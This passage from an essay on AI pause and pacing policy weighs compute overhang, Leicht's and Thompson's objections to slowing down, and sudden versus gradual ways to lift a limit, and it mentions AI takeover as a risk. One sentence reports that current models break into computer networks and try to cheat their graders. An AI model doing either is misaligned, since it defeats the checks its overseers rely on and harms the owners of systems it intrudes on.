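As a rough example, suppose a policy delays the start of the final stretch before transformative AI by a year and then ends suddenly. If compute triples in that year, developers enter the final stretch with three times as many chips as they would have had without the delay. Based on Parrack's figures for compute and research speed, they would then progress about 1.75 times as fast.

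| Final stretch without the policy | Final stretch after it | Late time lost | The delay is worthwhile if a late month is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 13.7 months | 10.3 months | 1.2 early months |
| 12 months | 6.8 months | 5.2 months | 2.3 early months |
| 6 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months | 4.7 early months |
| 3 months | 1.7 months | 1.3 months | 9.3 early months |

The delay does the most harm if the final stretch would otherwise have been long and gradual. If it would have lasted only three months, a reserve of chips can't shorten it by much. So people who expect a slow takeoff have more reason to worry about overhang than people who expect an intelligence explosion that takes only months.

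*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also considers someone who expects most useful safety work to happen in the last couple of years. It argues that even they should worry about the reserve built up during a pause only if developers can use it up within months, or a year at most. If that takes as long as those last years would have taken anyway, the pause doesn't shorten the time available for late safety work.

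The table rests on two pessimistic assumptions about slowing down. The first is that the policy ends all at once and that chipmakers keep expanding as if there were no policy. The second is that the year gained counts as early time. If Amodei is right that today's models are already well worth studying, a month gained now may be worth nearly as much as a month later, in which case the delay passes the test in every row. On the other hand, the table leaves out any better methods that researchers discover but don't use during the delay, which could make the final stretch even shorter.

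### The case against stopping

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects to a pause for a different reason. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a response to an earlier essay of his, he thinks the current situation is better than average because there is little spare compute, several developers compete, and liberal democracies control the supply of chips.

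In a reply to that response, Leicht argued that a pause would lose these advantages. Investors would stop paying for data centres, AI companies would shrink, and some chips would go to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. Governments and other determined groups might look for new ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to escape notice. The next attempt might need fewer chips from an international supply chain, and it might not start in the United States.

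This is a serious worry, but it fits poorly with the usual fear of overhang, because a pause that ruined the market for AI chips would leave fewer of them to power a jump. The two dangers can occur together only to a limited extent, for instance if a government buys up the data centres of a bankrupt developer. Leicht's critic thought compute overhang mattered little, because automating AI research would speed it up far more. The critic also replied that the purpose of a pause is to use the time to improve the situation, not to start again and hope for better luck.

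Another objection is that safety researchers need stronger models to test their ideas on. *AI pause will likely backfire* argued in 2023 that a pause would leave them with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. This objection is much weaker now that researchers have models that break into computer networks and try to cheat their graders.

Leicht accepts pacing because it lets people choose a speed instead of stopping and starting. Amodei also wants to slow down, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that fails, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to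 China. This plan deliberately risks the sudden restart Leicht fears, in exchange for a chance at an agreement that would make one unnecessary.

Parrack thinks the United States can risk pacing its AI development because its main advantage over China is compute, with about nine times as much. If it lost some of its research lead, it could regain it by moving chips back into research. That option makes a slowdown less risky for national security, but it also makes a later jump more likely. Pacing might also slow progress less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

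A more cynical objection is that slowing down would suit the companies that propose it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that their concern about safety is sincere but argues that the rapid improvement of models has created business problems for the leading developers. Slower progress, he argues, would ease these problems. He once expected developers to profit from selling a model together with the software that turns it into an agent, but became less sure after Microsoft said it was using its own software, which can run models from many companies. A developer under less pressure to release its next model could presumably put more work into its agent software.

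Thompson's argument is a good reason to have outsiders check what companies do when they say they are pacing, but it doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea. Slower progress would give customers more time to learn what existing models can do, so the deployment overhang Thompson points to would shrink even as spare chips or unused methods accumulated.

### Ending a limit suddenly or gradually

Whether a slowdown leads to a later jump depends largely on how it ends. Suppose a government abolishes the 15% cap overnight and a company goes back to using 64% of its compute for research. Its research compute more than quadruples and, on Parrack's figures, its research becomes about twice as fast. If the government instead raises the cap by five percentage points every three months, the company takes two and a half years to return to about the same share, and the government can stop raising the cap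 if something goes wrong.

A limit on loss could also fall in steps. If researchers kept finding improvements at the pace of 2026, nine months under the limit would store up enough improvements to reduce loss by about 0.12. If the limit then ended, a developer could use all of them in its next training run. If the agreement instead lowered the limit by 0.02 every two months, the same reduction would be spread over a year, and researchers could study a model at each level. This would restore much of the gradual progress that supporters of early scaling want, but later.

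AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for how a limit will end, for instance with a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests that replace it. Lifland and colleagues also see a complete pause as a stopgap until the government has measures that let training resume. They suggest adjusting the minimum shares for customers and safety as AI becomes more capable. Larsen and Dean want to use the year gained by a compute cap to set up something more durable, because they think a year alone is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over.

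Improvised limits are the most likely to end badly. Leicht expects that politicians who are frightened by AI progress and have no better plan ready will shut down a company or two, ban new models or order developers to use all their compute for customers. A government that imposes such a measure in a panic could easily drop it when the economic cost becomes clear or a rival country pulls ahead.

Lifting the limit gradually also requires every developer to keep obeying it while it lasts. That gets harder as unused methods accumulate, because the first company to break the rules gains more. A developer with a month's worth of unused methods has little reason to risk a penalty, but one with two years' worth could get far ahead of its rivals in a single training run.
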